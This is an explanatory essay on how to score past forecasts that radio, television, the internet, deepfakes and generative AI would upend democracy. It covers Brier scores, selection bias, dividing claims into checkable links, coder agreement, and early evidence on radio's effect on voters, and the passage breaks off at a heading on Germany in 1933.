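# Scoring past predictions that new media technologies would upend democracy

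## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Since the 1920s, politicians, engineers, scholars and journalists have predicted that each new medium would save or ruin democracy. They said this about radio, then television, the internet and social media, and they now say it about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions. Scoring one means finding the dated statement, working out what its author claimed would happen, and comparing that with what happened to votes, turnout, public trust or the institutions that run elections.

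The 2024 elections prompted more predictions. In December 2023 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation", though he said he hoped to be wrong (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 he led TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that helped journalists spot deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images of things that did not happen). When the group wound down its service after the US election, he told GeekWire that there had been plenty of deepfakes but no tsunami, and that he had been wrong. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) took much the same view of a year in which people in 72 countries could vote. It concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not happened, or at least that AI had not caused it.

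The warnings about 2024 may have been a false alarm, but a single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster and weaker still about a technology. If a wrecked election year had been 80% likely, the year would still have passed quietly one time in five, and everyone who gave the warning would have looked foolish. Etzioni told GeekWire that an attack that failed to appear in 2024 may still come. The conclusion that the warnings were wrong is also less certain than it sounds. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics, writing for Brookings, described themselves as "still working in the dark" on AI's electoral impact, and they built an archive of campaigns' AI-made material because so much of the talk was speculation.

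A century of forecasts may show more than a single forecast can. If forecasters gave each of five new media an 80% chance of causing upheaval, and that probability was right, the chance that none of the five would cause it is only about 1 in 3,000. A long run of such misses would therefore suggest that 80% was too high. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats the five forecasts as independent, and people who worry about a new medium have often read what others wrote about the last one. An essay on The Society Pages, a social science site, describes commentators replaying "surprisingly similar themes of hope and dread" each time.

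### Three meanings of "upend democracy"

Forecasters seldom say which kind of damage they mean. *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), a summary of the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey, lists disrupted elections, deeper polarisation and greater distrust of governments and the media together as effects of misinformation, though any one of these could happen without the others.

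The narrowest claim is that a medium will decide an election, so that somebody wins who would otherwise have lost. Scoring it means comparing the medium's effect on vote share with the winning margin. A medium that moves half a percentage point of the vote decides a race with a margin of 0.3 points, but not one with a margin of four. So this kind of forecast is partly a forecast of how close the race will be, which has little to do with the technology.

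A broader claim is that a medium will change how citizens think and take part in politics. Turnout is the easiest measure to use, because governments count it at every election and the figures go back well before modern opinion polling. Forecasts from the 1920s can be scored against few other measures. But turnout misses a lot, since people can vote in the same numbers while growing angrier or worse informed.

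The third claim concerns institutions: courts, election offices, the press, and the habit of accepting defeat. One measure is the share of voters who believe that the declared winner won legitimately. According to Fortune, 57% of Republicans in late 2023 believed that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. That was before the first US presidential election in which convincing AI fakes were readily available, so any attempt to attribute distrust in later elections to AI has to use that figure as its baseline.

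*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) separates epistemic effects, on citizens' ability to make informed choices, from material effects, on how elections and government operate, and foundational effects, on the principles of democracy. Under this scheme, a deepfake that moves votes is epistemic, and a flood of bogus paperwork that swamps an election office is material. The paper describes foundational effects as diffuse and long-lasting, which makes forecasts about them hard to score. A forecast about who wins an election can be checked on election night, but one about the slow weakening of institutions may take decades to settle, and until then the forecaster can say that it needs more time.

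### A trend after a technology and an effect of it

If turnout falls in the ten years after a new medium arrives, that fall is a trend. The medium's effect is the part of the fall that would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe that part directly, because the country did not also go through those ten years without the medium. Most scoring errors, whether they favor a prediction or count against it, come from treating the trend as the effect.

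The results of the US midterms of November 2026 are easy to misread as evidence that AI-generated ads don't sway voters. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending on these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and traced 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans then took heavy losses. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) may well be right about the ads' effect, but the losses alone can't establish it, because without the ads the party might have lost by more or by less. The growth in spending shows only that campaigns used the tool, and the multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was tiny.

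A field experiment gets around this by randomly choosing which people, households or districts will receive something in ordinary life, such as an ad or a visit from a canvasser, and leaving the rest alone. With enough people, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, income, party loyalty and even traits nobody thought to measure. If they later vote differently by more than chance would produce, the ad or the visit is the reason. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment, showing about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. They found changes in who turned out, but these were far smaller than pundits tend to assume, and it took a study of that size to distinguish them from zero.

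An effect measured in a survey experiment may not carry over to an election. Summerfield and colleagues collected trials in which people read political messages written by a language model and then answered questions. In one, messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4% on average. A shift of that size in votes would be enough to change the result of a close election. But the participants read the messages because a researcher showed them, they answered soon afterwards, and the questions were about policies. Only a field experiment can test whether the same text would reach a busy person shortly before an election, hold their attention, and still affect their vote.

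Researchers can't go back and assign radio access by lottery in the 1930s, so they look for a natural experiment, an accident that did roughly what a lottery would have done. Differences in signal strength are the classic example. A hill can block reception in one town while a similar town a few miles away gets a clear signal, and the hill's location has nothing to do with politics. Suppose turnout fell by six points in the towns that could hear the station and by four points in the towns that could not. A simple before-and-after comparison would put radio's effect at six points. Comparing the two groups of towns puts it at two, with the other four attributed to whatever affected both groups.

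This comparison assumes that which towns got good reception was an accident. If the company put its transmitters near growing cities, the towns with good reception already differed from the others before the station opened, and part of the two-point difference is due to that growth. Careful studies check for this, for instance by comparing trends in the two groups of towns before the station opened.

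Both methods also miss any effect that reaches exposed and unexposed people alike, because they measure only the difference between the two groups. If parties start choosing candidates who look good on television, for example, voters without a television get those candidates too. These studies are therefore good evidence on votes and turnout, but much poorer evidence on whether a medium weakened institutions for a whole country at once.

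### Putting a number on a forecast

Once the outcome is known, some forecasts can get an exact score. The usual tool comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to solve a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau: many scoring systems tempted forecasters to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier's remedy was to have them state a probability and then to square the miss. Write the forecast *f* as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* forecasts,

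Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*f* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Take an event that does not happen. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. One who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Had the event happened, the two would have swapped scores. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* adds a useful landmark: someone who answers 50% to every question always ends up with 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better to shrug. Brier's original formula also counts the error on the event *not* happening, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. A figure from an older paper can look twice as bad as it is.

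The squaring is what makes honesty pay. If the true chance of an event is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second part vanishes only when *f* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who rounds up to certainty expects 0.30. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42 and the other 0.30, so rounding up would give the better score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives this as the reason for preferring the Brier score to simple distance. It also reports what counted as good scores in early 2026 on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. After an adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters,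 people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.086, and the best AI systems scored 0.103.

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the natural one is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no skill could do no better than to say 30% every time, which would score 0.42 on the original doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Dividing 0.19 by 0.42 and subtracting the result from one gives a skill score of about 0.55, where zero means no better than the base rate and one means perfect.

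The comparison matters more for elections because the dramatic outcomes are rare. If something happens in one election out of twenty, a person who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, which looks very good but takes no insight. It is also harder than with rain to decide what counts as the same kind of event. A deepfake released two days before a vote could belong with earlier deepfakes, with earlier last-minute smears of any sort, or with all campaign advertising, and each choice gives a different base rate.

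Calibration is a separate test, and it needs many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about seventy of them. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. When they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could roughly tell wet days from dry ones, but they were much too confident when they predicted rain. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who always repeats the base rate is also calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be wet.

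Most forecasts about media and democracy don't state a probability. If a scorer reads Etzioni's "expect" as 80%, the failed prediction scores 0.64; if they read it as 60%, it scores 0.36. The World Economic Forum said misinformation "may" disrupt elections, which fits almost any probability and almost any result. For statements like these, it is often more honest to say whether the predicted event happened than to give a numerical score.

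### Hopes count too

The same rules apply to predictions of benefits. Summerfield and colleagues pair every danger on their list with a possible benefit, such as automated fact-checking or help for opponents in finding common ground, and each benefit becomes a forecast once someone gives it a date. Leaving these forecasts out would skew the record, especially because recent opinion is so pessimistic. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2024 Pew survey in which nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI's uses in that year's election to be mostly bad as mostly good.

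One such hope is that chatbots will give voters better information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that chatbots' answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, though less often when the question was in Spanish. The paper also cites a Pew finding that only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. Someone who predicted better-informed voters would get some credit for the chatbots' accuracy but little for how many people used them, and would still have to show that voters ended up knowing more.

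Sceptics make forecasts too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* predicts that these systems "will not upend democracy anytime soon". If that means that no AI-made fake will decide a national election before 2030, it could turn out false, and its authors would deserve credit if it held. But the prediction gives no date and doesn't define "upend", so as written it is about as hard to test as the Forum's "may".

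## Collecting predictions and making them checkable

Most predictions about media and democracy are about as loosely worded as these, and a scorer who threw them all out would have few left. They become usable if the scorer decides four things in order: where to look for predictions, what to record about each one, how to divide a claim into parts that can be checked against evidence, and how to test whether someone else would have scored it the same way. The order matters because anyone who already knows the outcome can bias each of these choices without noticing.

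### Choosing where to look

The scorer first picks a source, before checking how any of its predictions turned out. The source could be a survey of experts, a set of hearing transcripts, a yearly risk report or a newspaper archive. The scorer then writes down a rule, such as "every statement in these hearings about how television will affect voting", and collects every statement that fits it, including the dull ones.

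Starting from famous quotations is much easier, but lists of them can't show how often experts are wrong. George Mason University's *Poor Predictions about Technology* is a typical list, and quotes Thomas Watson of IBM as seeing a world market for "maybe five computers" in 1943. Quartz published a list of 20 such failures and used it to explain how expertise becomes a trap for people thinking about the future. Every item on these lists was chosen because it failed, so the failure rate would be 100% even if experts were usually right.

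Even a milder version of the same bias greatly inflates the apparent failure rate. Suppose half of all predictions about a medium fail, and a failure is ten times as likely as a success to be quoted decades later. Ten of every eleven quoted predictions (91%) will then be failures. If only one prediction in five fails, 71% of those quoted will still be failures. In both cases, someone working from quotations would conclude that forecasters were hopeless.

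The quotations are often unreliable. In 1876 the telegraph company Western Union turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, and the George Mason list quotes an internal memo saying that the device had "too many shortcomings". American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* instead reports that the company's president, William Orton, asked what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". Elon University reprints a long committee report that calls the idea "idiotic", but warns that some people think the account is apocryphal.

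Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are, if a collection includes only their successes. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, point out that pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to be exactly right.

A complete list looks different from either kind of collection. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, against half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. These forecasts were about what machines would do, so their accuracy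 is little evidence of whether Kahn and Wiener could have forecast how the machines would affect elections.

The ideal source is a set of forecasts that researchers collected in order to score them. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* includes Tetlock's study of expert political judgment in this group and distinguishes it from forecasts collected for everyday use, such as surveys of economists. Nobody seems to have run a study like Tetlock's on radio in the 1920s. For older media, a scorer has to work with whatever predictions people happened to publish.

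### The telephone study and the internet database

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, showed how to do that in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Pool and his students read official documents, engineers' publications, speeches by government and business leaders, and marketing material, and collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Some were only about how people would use the telephone. Others were about how society would change once it was widespread, or tied a particular use to a particular change. The predictions included political hopes that the telephone would further democracy, help grassroots organizers and bring about world peace.

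Pool also asked who had forecast well. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), the best forecasts came from people who considered both whether something was technically possible and whether enough people would pay for it. Most of the predictions contained little market analysis. The hope that the telephone would defeat crime, which looks naive now, came from journalists and reformers rather than telephone developers or law enforcement experts.

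Market reasoning alone wasn't enough to make a good prediction. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued that Americans needed telephones more than the British did, because Britain had a "superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". His point about demand was sensible, but he assumed the supply of errand boys wouldn't change.

Pool's finding is plausible, but he looked for what the good forecasters had in common after he knew which forecasts were good. With 186 predictions, he was likely to find some shared trait. A fair test would check whether the same trait could identify the accurate forecasts in a new set before the outcomes were known. In a passage that American Heritage quotes, Pool acknowledged that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

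In 2001 Lee Rainie, director of the Pew Internet & American Life Project, suggested that Elon University repeat Pool's exercise for the internet. Book and Frontani made the first attempt, collecting 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995, mainly in *The New York Times* and *Wired*. They found many of these by searching a news database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast". That kind of search misses writers who simply stated what the internet would do, without using any of those words.

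A class led by Janna Quitney Anderson then built a much larger collection, the Elon/Pew database of more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995. According to Elon University, the team spent a month identifying 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s and eight months searching for their predictions. It also kept other people's predictions as it came across them, and ended up with about a thousand forecasters in nearly 500 publications. The team acknowledges that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The collection may also be biased toward optimists, because a list of leading figures drawn up years later probably favors people whom the internet's success had made famous, and they were more likely to have been optimistic.

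Neither project graded its predictions. The database team thought it was too soon, and Book and Frontani found most of the statements impossible to measure. Even so, WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates?* (2012) reported that the Elon researchers had found most predictions of the previous 20 years "prescient and quite accurate". Without a published verdict on each prediction, nobody else can check that claim, so it should count as an informed impression.

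Book and Frontani also listed what nobody had predicted, which scorers seldom do. Early forecasters said very little about online advertising, and only one mentioned spam. A score based on stated predictions can't penalize these omissions, so a group of forecasters could score perfectly even if they all missed the main thing that happened.

### What to record

The second step is to fill in the same seven entries for every prediction: the speaker, the date, the medium, the outcome, its size, the horizon (the date by which the outcome should have happened) and the probability. If the speaker gave no size or horizon, the scorer writes "not stated" for now.

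The Elon/Pew database covers the first few entries well. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* lists fields for the predictor's name and background, the date, the topic and the publication, and the team left out statements that had no clear date. The database has no fields for size, horizon or probability, which is reasonable for a historical archive, but a scorer needs all three.

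Some of the database's entries on democracy name no outcome that could be checked. Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News, wrote in 1995 that communications technology would be "neither democracy's savior nor its terminator" but would have enormous influence for better and for worse. Elon University files this as a prediction, and it may well be wise, but no turnout figure or opinion poll could ever count against it. In another entry, from a 1992 *Forbes* article, the lawyer Peter Huber notes that networks can tally national opinion instantly and then asks where this will lead.

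Such statements should stay in the collection with the verdict "cannot be checked". Dropping them would make the forecasters look more precise than they were. Older warnings have the same weakness. Grogan (1999), in *Democracy, Technology, and the Doom's Day Prophecies*, observed that predictions of democracy's end "have room to be both right and wrong", since American democracy ended in the form the prophets knew but continued in another.

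Most of the forecasts that Book and Frontani read had time frames like "in the years ahead", but a few gave numbers. Negroponte guessed that one billion people would be online by 2000. He drew a lot of criticism for it, although the guess can be checked against a count of users in 2000 and almost nobody else had offered anything so testable. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted in 1992 that there would be 100 million American users by the end of the decade and tens of millions more abroad. In 1994 his figure was 300 million worldwide. Cerf's two predictions need separate entries, because a scorer who kept only one could choose whichever made him look better or worse.

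The record of a prediction should include its probability. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) recounts Pool's example of an analyst facing three possible outcomes with chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The sensible forecast is the third, but the analyst should expect it to be wrong, since there is a 0.6 chance that one of the others happens. If the record shows only the analyst's pick, someone who understood the odds perfectly looks the same as someone who was certain and mistaken.

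### Five links, each with its own verdict

Many predictions combine several claims. For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) asked experts in 2004 about the claim that the internet would enlarge people's social networks and so raise trust in society. Many accepted the first part but doubted the second, a difference that a single verdict on the whole claim would have hidden.

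The third step is therefore to divide each claim into five links. Capability is whether the technology can do what the forecaster described. Use is whether anyone did it in politics. Reach is how many voters encountered the result. The effect on people is a change in what they believed or did, and the effect on the outcome is a change such as a different winner or a lower turnout. Each link gets one of five verdicts: happened, partly happened, did not happen, not yet due, or cannot be checked. "Partly happened" means a change in the predicted direction that was smaller than predicted or occurred in only some of the places the forecaster named.

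The links need different kinds of evidence, and for capability, one good demonstration is enough. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) cites an online quiz using a fake video of Richard Nixon, in which 49% of visitors thought the altered face was real and 65% thought the voice was. People who choose to take an online quiz aren't typical voters, but the result shows that such a fake could fool many people.

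One confirmed case is enough to show that a technology was used. Showing that nobody used it is much harder, because that requires a search that would have found any cases that existed. In Facebook's 2020 contest for deepfake-detection software, the winning program missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection. If researchers had relied on a tool like that and found nothing, they could not have ruled out a few well-made fakes.

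Reach is the number of people who saw the material, but companies usually publish other figures. Twitter said it had put warning labels on 300,000 misleading tweets around the 2020 US election, 0.2% of all election-related posts. A tweet with no readers adds as much to this count as one with a million. A more useful figure would be the share of voters who saw the material or, better still, the share who saw it before they had made up their minds.

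Evidence of an effect on people has to come from a field experiment or a natural experiment. An effect on the outcome then takes some arithmetic. If a share *r* of voters saw a message and a net share *s* of those switched from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by about

2 × *r* × *s*

because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 20% of voters saw a fake and 1% of them switched, the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points, enough to reverse a result of 0.3. If the same people had stayed at home instead, the margin would have moved by only about 0.2 points and the winner would have won anyway. A forecast that "disinformation will cost her the election" can therefore be right or wrong depending on whether it changes people's minds or just puts them off voting.

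### "No effect found" and "a small effect"

Reports often treat failing to detect an effect as showing that there was none, and much of the scoring depends on distinguishing the two. In an invented example, a candidate loses a two-way race by 49.5% to 50.5% after a damaging deepfake circulates. Researchers recruit 4,000 people, show the deepfake to half of them, and ask everyone how they would vote. Support for the candidate is 0.2 points lower among those who saw it. The difference is well within what chance would produce, and a newspaper reports that the deepfake had no effect.

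The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that the data leave reasonably open. For two groups of 2,000, it extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate, so the fake may have lowered the candidate's support by as much as 3.3 points or raised it by as much as 2.9. That range includes a loss of half a point, which was enough to decide the race. If only a fifth of voters saw the fake, the range shrinks to between a loss of 0.66 points and a gain of 0.58. It still includes a half-point loss, so the right verdict on the outcome is "cannot be checked".

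Now suppose the researchers had recruited about 307,000 people for each group and found the same 0.2-point difference. The interval would run from a loss of 0.45 points to a gain of 0.05. Because it includes zero, this study would also be reported as finding "no effect". But the interval excludes a loss of half a point, even if every voter saw the fake. If answers in the experiment are a fair guide to votes, the verdict on a forecast that the fake would decide the race is "did not happen". The smaller study has the same estimate but does not count against that forecast.

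The size of the predicted effect matters here too. If the forecaster said only that deepfakes would lose some candidates votes, the larger study doesn't refute the prediction, since a loss of 0.2 or 0.4 points is still possible. When a prediction gives no size, the scorer has to decide, before looking at the results, the smallest effect that would make the claim worth making.

### A second coder

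The fourth step is to have two people code every prediction separately and then publish how often they disagreed. Someone checking an answer that is already filled in will tend to let it stand. In the Elon/Pew database, one coder assigned each predictor to a category and one other person verified it. The project describes these labels as subjective.

Book and Frontani reported 89% to 100% agreement across the stages of their coding. They also tried to sort the forecasters into academics, industry experts, engineers and journalists, but gave up because so many people belonged in more than one group. Dropping a category that coders can't apply is a good result of this step.

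Two coders can often agree by chance when most claims get the same verdict. If each coder assigned verdicts at random, giving "did not happen" to nine claims in ten, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders actually agreed on 89% of claims, kappa would be (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

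It also helps to record whether the coders disagreed about the evidence or about what the prediction meant. More evidence may settle the first kind of disagreement, but no later event will settle the second, so the honest course there is to publish both readings.

### A hard case

*Deep Fakes* (2018), by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, contains a good example of a prediction that careful people can read in more than one way. They posted the paper in July 2018 and last revised it in December 2019. In the 2019 version, as Meneses quotes it, they wrote that deepfakes aimed at elections are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", provided that people make and time them "well enough".

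The speakers, the date and the medium are clear. The predicted outcome is an election with a different winner, and "bound to" suggests a probability close to 1. The speakers don't specify a size (how many elections, or how important) or a horizon, since "sooner or later" sets no time limit.

If "well enough" in the condition means well enough to change the result, the sentence is true by definition and is not a prediction. It is a forecast only if Chesney and Citron also expected someone to succeed, which "sooner or later" implies.

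On a broad reading, which is close to the literal wording, they predicted that a deepfake would change the winner of at least one election, somewhere, at some time. That is very likely to come true, even if deepfakes rarely decide elections. Suppose the chance of a deepfake deciding any one election is only 1 in 1,000, and treat elections as independent. The chance of at least one such case in *n* elections is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 elections and 95% after 3,000. If village councils count, the world holds that many elections quickly. Someone could therefore make this prediction and still think that a deepfake had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the next presidential election.

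Under the broad reading, a scorer can also never mark the prediction wrong. One proven case would change the verdict on the outcome to "happened", but until then the verdict stays "not yet due", whether in 2026 or 2066.

Meneses reads the sentence more narrowly, listing it among the warnings about the 2020 US presidential election. On that reading, the horizon is November 2020 and the predicted outcome is a different president. This gives little weight to the phrase "sooner or later", but it fits how such warnings are used, because legislators and companies reading them in 2019 had to decide what to do about the coming election. The verdict on this reading is "did not happen", and the prediction failed at an early step in the causal chain. According to Meneses, thousands of deepfakes circulated in the year before the vote, most of them pornographic and hundreds apparently harmless, but malicious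 political ones did not appear. If "bound to" means 95%, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.90 on this reading, which is close to the worst possible, and no score on the broad reading.

Moving the deadline changes the verdict again. If the deadline is the end of 2024, people had clearly used political deepfakes by then, since Oren Etzioni's group found plenty that year. But The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls their effect on the 2024 presidential result difficult to quantify, so the verdict on whether they affected the outcome becomes "cannot be checked" unless better evidence turns up.

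A scorer shouldn't avoid these problems by substituting a milder statement. Claims about what is possible are much easier to defend than "bound to", and they need their own entries. For example, an op-ed posted by Stanford CIS, a law school research center, warned that a deepfake released the night before a vote "could tip the election", and UVA Today's *Is That Real?* quotes a claim that the potential to sway an election "is real".

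The second half of Chesney and Citron's sentence also needs its own entry. They expected deepfakes to "cast a shadow of illegitimacy" over more elections than they tipped. This prediction does include a rough size, because it compares two counts. It also shows that the five links don't always run in order. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the ailing president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video that the military took for a fake. By Meneses's account, it was real. The idea of deepfakes had an effect without anyone using one, so a scorer who stopped at "use: did not happen" would have missed it.

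### Writing up the result

A finished entry records the claim as the scorer read it, the horizon, the verdict on each link, and the strength of the evidence. Evidence is strong if it comes from a reliable count, a clear demonstration, or an experiment precise enough to confirm or rule out an effect of the predicted size. It is moderate if a reasonable search or several independent studies support the verdict but leave a real gap, and weak if it rests on anecdotes or press reports. The grade applies to the verdict, so a confident forecast can be marked "did not happen" on weak evidence, and readers should treat that verdict as tentative.

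For the broad reading, the evidence for the middle links comes from scattered cases. An Italian satirical show broadcast a deepfake of the politician Matteo Renzi insulting colleagues. As it spread online, many people thought it was real and were outraged. This shows some reach and some effect on people, but nobody measured whether it changed votes.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
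|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake changes the winner of at least one election anywhere (Chesney and Citron, broad reading) | Not stated | Capability: happened. Use: happened. Reach: partly happened. Effect on people: partly happened. Effect on the outcome: not yet due. | Strong for capability and use; weak for reach and effect on people |
| A deepfake changes the winner of the 2020 US presidential election (Chesney and Citron, narrow reading) | November 2020 | Capability: happened. Use: did not happen. Reach, effect on people and effect on the outcome: did not happen. | Strong for capability; moderate for the rest, since detection tools were poor and Meneses relied on secondary accounts |

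## Radio, 1920s to 1940s

Researchers know far more about the last two links for radio than for deepfakes. Economists have matched old transmitter records to election returns and estimated how many votes particular broadcasts shifted. The forecasts about radio are as loosely worded as any, but they can be checked against solid evidence.

### Hopes, fears and the needle

In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, said that radio could reach millions of people at once and give them a "widening vision of national problems and national events". Elon University's database of internet predictions includes the statement because a 1995 *Wired* article quoted it to show that internet enthusiasts were repeating an old story. Hoover also said that somebody had an obligation to make the programs worth hearing. Because of that condition, bad programs would be blamed on the broadcasters rather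 than treated as evidence against his forecast.

*From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002) collects bolder predictions from radio's early years. *The New Republic*, an American political magazine, praised radio for finding "a way to dispense with political middlemen", and thought that nobody would win the radio vote without speaking fully and candidly. Another commentator expected radio to put an end to demagogues. He or she reasoned that listeners couldn't see a speaker's gestures, so "personality will count for nothing", and that the rhetoric of the "soap box spellbinder" was probably finished wherever there was a microphone. This prediction has no deadline, but it is unusually easy to refute because a single spellbinder with a large radio following would be enough.

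In 1924 Germany's interior minister, Karl Jarres, argued that the state should regulate radio because uncontrolled political broadcasting might have an abusive influence on the masses, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues. In 1927 *The New Republic* complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". Soon after the election of March 1933, Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told radio producers that radio must indoctrinate the party's supporters "so thoroughly that no one can break away any more".

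Media scholars call the view of the audience behind such statements the hypodermic-needle model. It treats a broadcast as an injection that has roughly the effect the sender intended on each listener, who doesn't weigh the message against existing beliefs or talk it over with friends. Few scholars ever defended the idea in such a simple form, and the name has been more popular with critics. The model is still useful because it implies two testable claims, that most people who hear a message will respond to it and that people who start with different beliefs will respond in much the same way.

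### The Martian panic

The best-known evidence that radio audiences were helpless is the reaction to Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on October 30, 1938. The play presented a Martian landing in New Jersey as news flashes interrupting a dance program, and the next day newspapers reported mass hysteria. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, studied the reaction in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). *Anatomy of a Panic*, Time's review of the book, reported that 1,200,000 listeners "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

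Cantril's own claim was milder. He estimated that about six million people heard the play and that 1.2 million of them were frightened or disturbed, which could mean anything from brief unease to flight. Even by his figures, four in five listeners were neither. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) likewise notes that Cantril found only a small percentage of panic responses, and a Macmillan textbook credits him with arguing against the needle model as an explanation. His study, which made the panic famous among academics, was therefore already poor evidence for the needle model that people use it to illustrate.

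The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow went further in a 2013 *Slate* article, arguing that the panic was "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable" on the night, according to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*. They pointed out that newspapers had reason to fear radio as a competitor, and that a survey CBS ordered the next day found very few listeners. W. Joseph Campbell, who wrote *Getting It Wrong*, read dozens of news accounts from the following day. He said in Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* that they were largely anecdotal and couldn't support a claim that even tens of thousands of people had panicked.

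The critics are convincing about the newspapers. Their case is weaker if they mean that hardly anyone was frightened, because nobody counted frightened people that evening and CBS had an interest in a small number. Cantril's estimate is also open to doubt, because interviewers questioned people weeks later, after the press had told the whole country that there had been a panic. Reason's *Fake News and False Memories* adds that Cantril was lecturing students on the meaning of the event within days, before he had done the research. It seems fair to conclude that some listeners were scared and very few did anything about it. In any case, an hour's fright about Martians doesn't show that radio could change how people voted.

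### Erie County, 1940

Two of Cantril's collaborators, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hazel Gaudet, soon studied votes directly. With Bernard Berelson, they followed the 1940 presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed the same panel of about 600 people repeatedly between May and November, so they could see which individuals changed their minds, whereas an ordinary poll would have shown only the totals.

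Radio had a wide reach by the 1940 presidential campaign. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) cites a Gallup survey in which 52% of voters named radio as their main source of information in that campaign, against 38% for newspapers. Yet *The People's Choice* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 1944) reported that only about 8% of its voter panel switched parties during the campaign. For roughly half, the campaign only reinforced the choice they had already made in May.

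That only 8% of the panel switched candidates is strong evidence against the idea that most people respond to what they hear, but much weaker evidence that radio had no effect on elections. If all of the 8% had moved in the same direction, the margin between the candidates would have shifted by 16 points, more than Roosevelt's national winning margin of about 10. If 5% had gone one way and 3% the other, the shift would still have been four points. The panel also cannot isolate radio's effect, since the switchers also read newspapers, argued with relatives and followed the war in Europe. If a broadcast stopped a wavering supporter from leaving, the study would record no change.

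Both parties were also on the air in 1940, so the effects of their broadcasts may have partly cancelled out. To measure radio's effect when only one side uses it, researchers need a place where the other side was kept off the air.

### Germany before and after January 1933

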